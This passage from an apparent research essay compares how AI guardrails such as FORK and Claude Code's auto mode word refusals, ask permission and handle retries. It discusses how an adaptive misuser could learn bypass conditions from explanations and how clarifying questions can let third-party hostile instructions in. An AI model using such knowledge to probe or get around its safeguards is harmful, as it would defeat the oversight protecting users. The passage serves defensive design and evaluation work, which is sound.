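FORK's ban on asking for a claim still makes sense in a chat. It would rule out "Is this your box?" if answering yes would get the user the solution. It would allow asking which permitted help the user wants, because that question, like the request-grounded message, points to something safe without revealing a condition that an attacker could pretend to meet.

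*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites earlier work showing that brief refusals frustrate people in chat too. An assistant can still explain what it won't provide and what it can do instead without stating the exact rule. Policy-based refusals, one of the categories Li and colleagues use, need particular care because they give the system's own rules as the reason for refusing and could easily reveal the condition for getting past them.

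When an agent tries again after a refusal, FORK instructs the guardrail to add a useful new fact or say that its position hasn't changed, rather than repeat its explanation. A new fact may help a stuck agent, but it could also give a persistent misuser another clue after every attempt. An assistant that can't tell who is asking should usually say that its position hasn't changed.

A clarifying question also comes earlier than these messages. FORK explains a rejection after it has decided, whereas an assistant that asks about purpose before deciding reveals that the answer may affect its decision, however carefully it words the question.

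Claude Code's auto mode takes a different approach, because it mainly protects honest users from an agent's mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that after a block, Claude usually finds a safer route or asks the user for permission to go ahead. FORK forbids its guardrail from asking for permission because an attacker may be able to write the reply. Asking is reasonable if the reply comes from an honest user, but it would not stop a misuser. Anthropic designed auto mode's guardrail never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the user's systems, even with the user's permission.

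Even an honest user's permission can be weak evidence that a command is safe. Anthropic reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task and received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval requests. Only 13.6 per cent rejected it, while Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user to approve actions. This limits how many explanations an attacker could collect in one session, though Anthropic doesn't give that as the reason.

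Asking for clarification can also let in hostile instructions from a third party. In May 2026, Sehwag and colleagues found this in most of the models they tested, although the effect stayed close to zero for Claude Opus 4.7.

FORK's method could test clarifying questions. Researchers could give the same adaptive misuser a bare refusal, an open question or a closed question, then compare how often its later attempts succeed. They could also measure how many honest users get help after each reply. The misuser would need to apply what it learned in one conversation to the next, whereas FORK-World's attacker starts each of its five attempts afresh. The test would also need a measure of what the misuser learned, such as Glukhov and colleagues' formula, because FORK counts only harmful actions that take effect. It would miss a closed question that named a hazardous option the misuser hadn't yet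 used.
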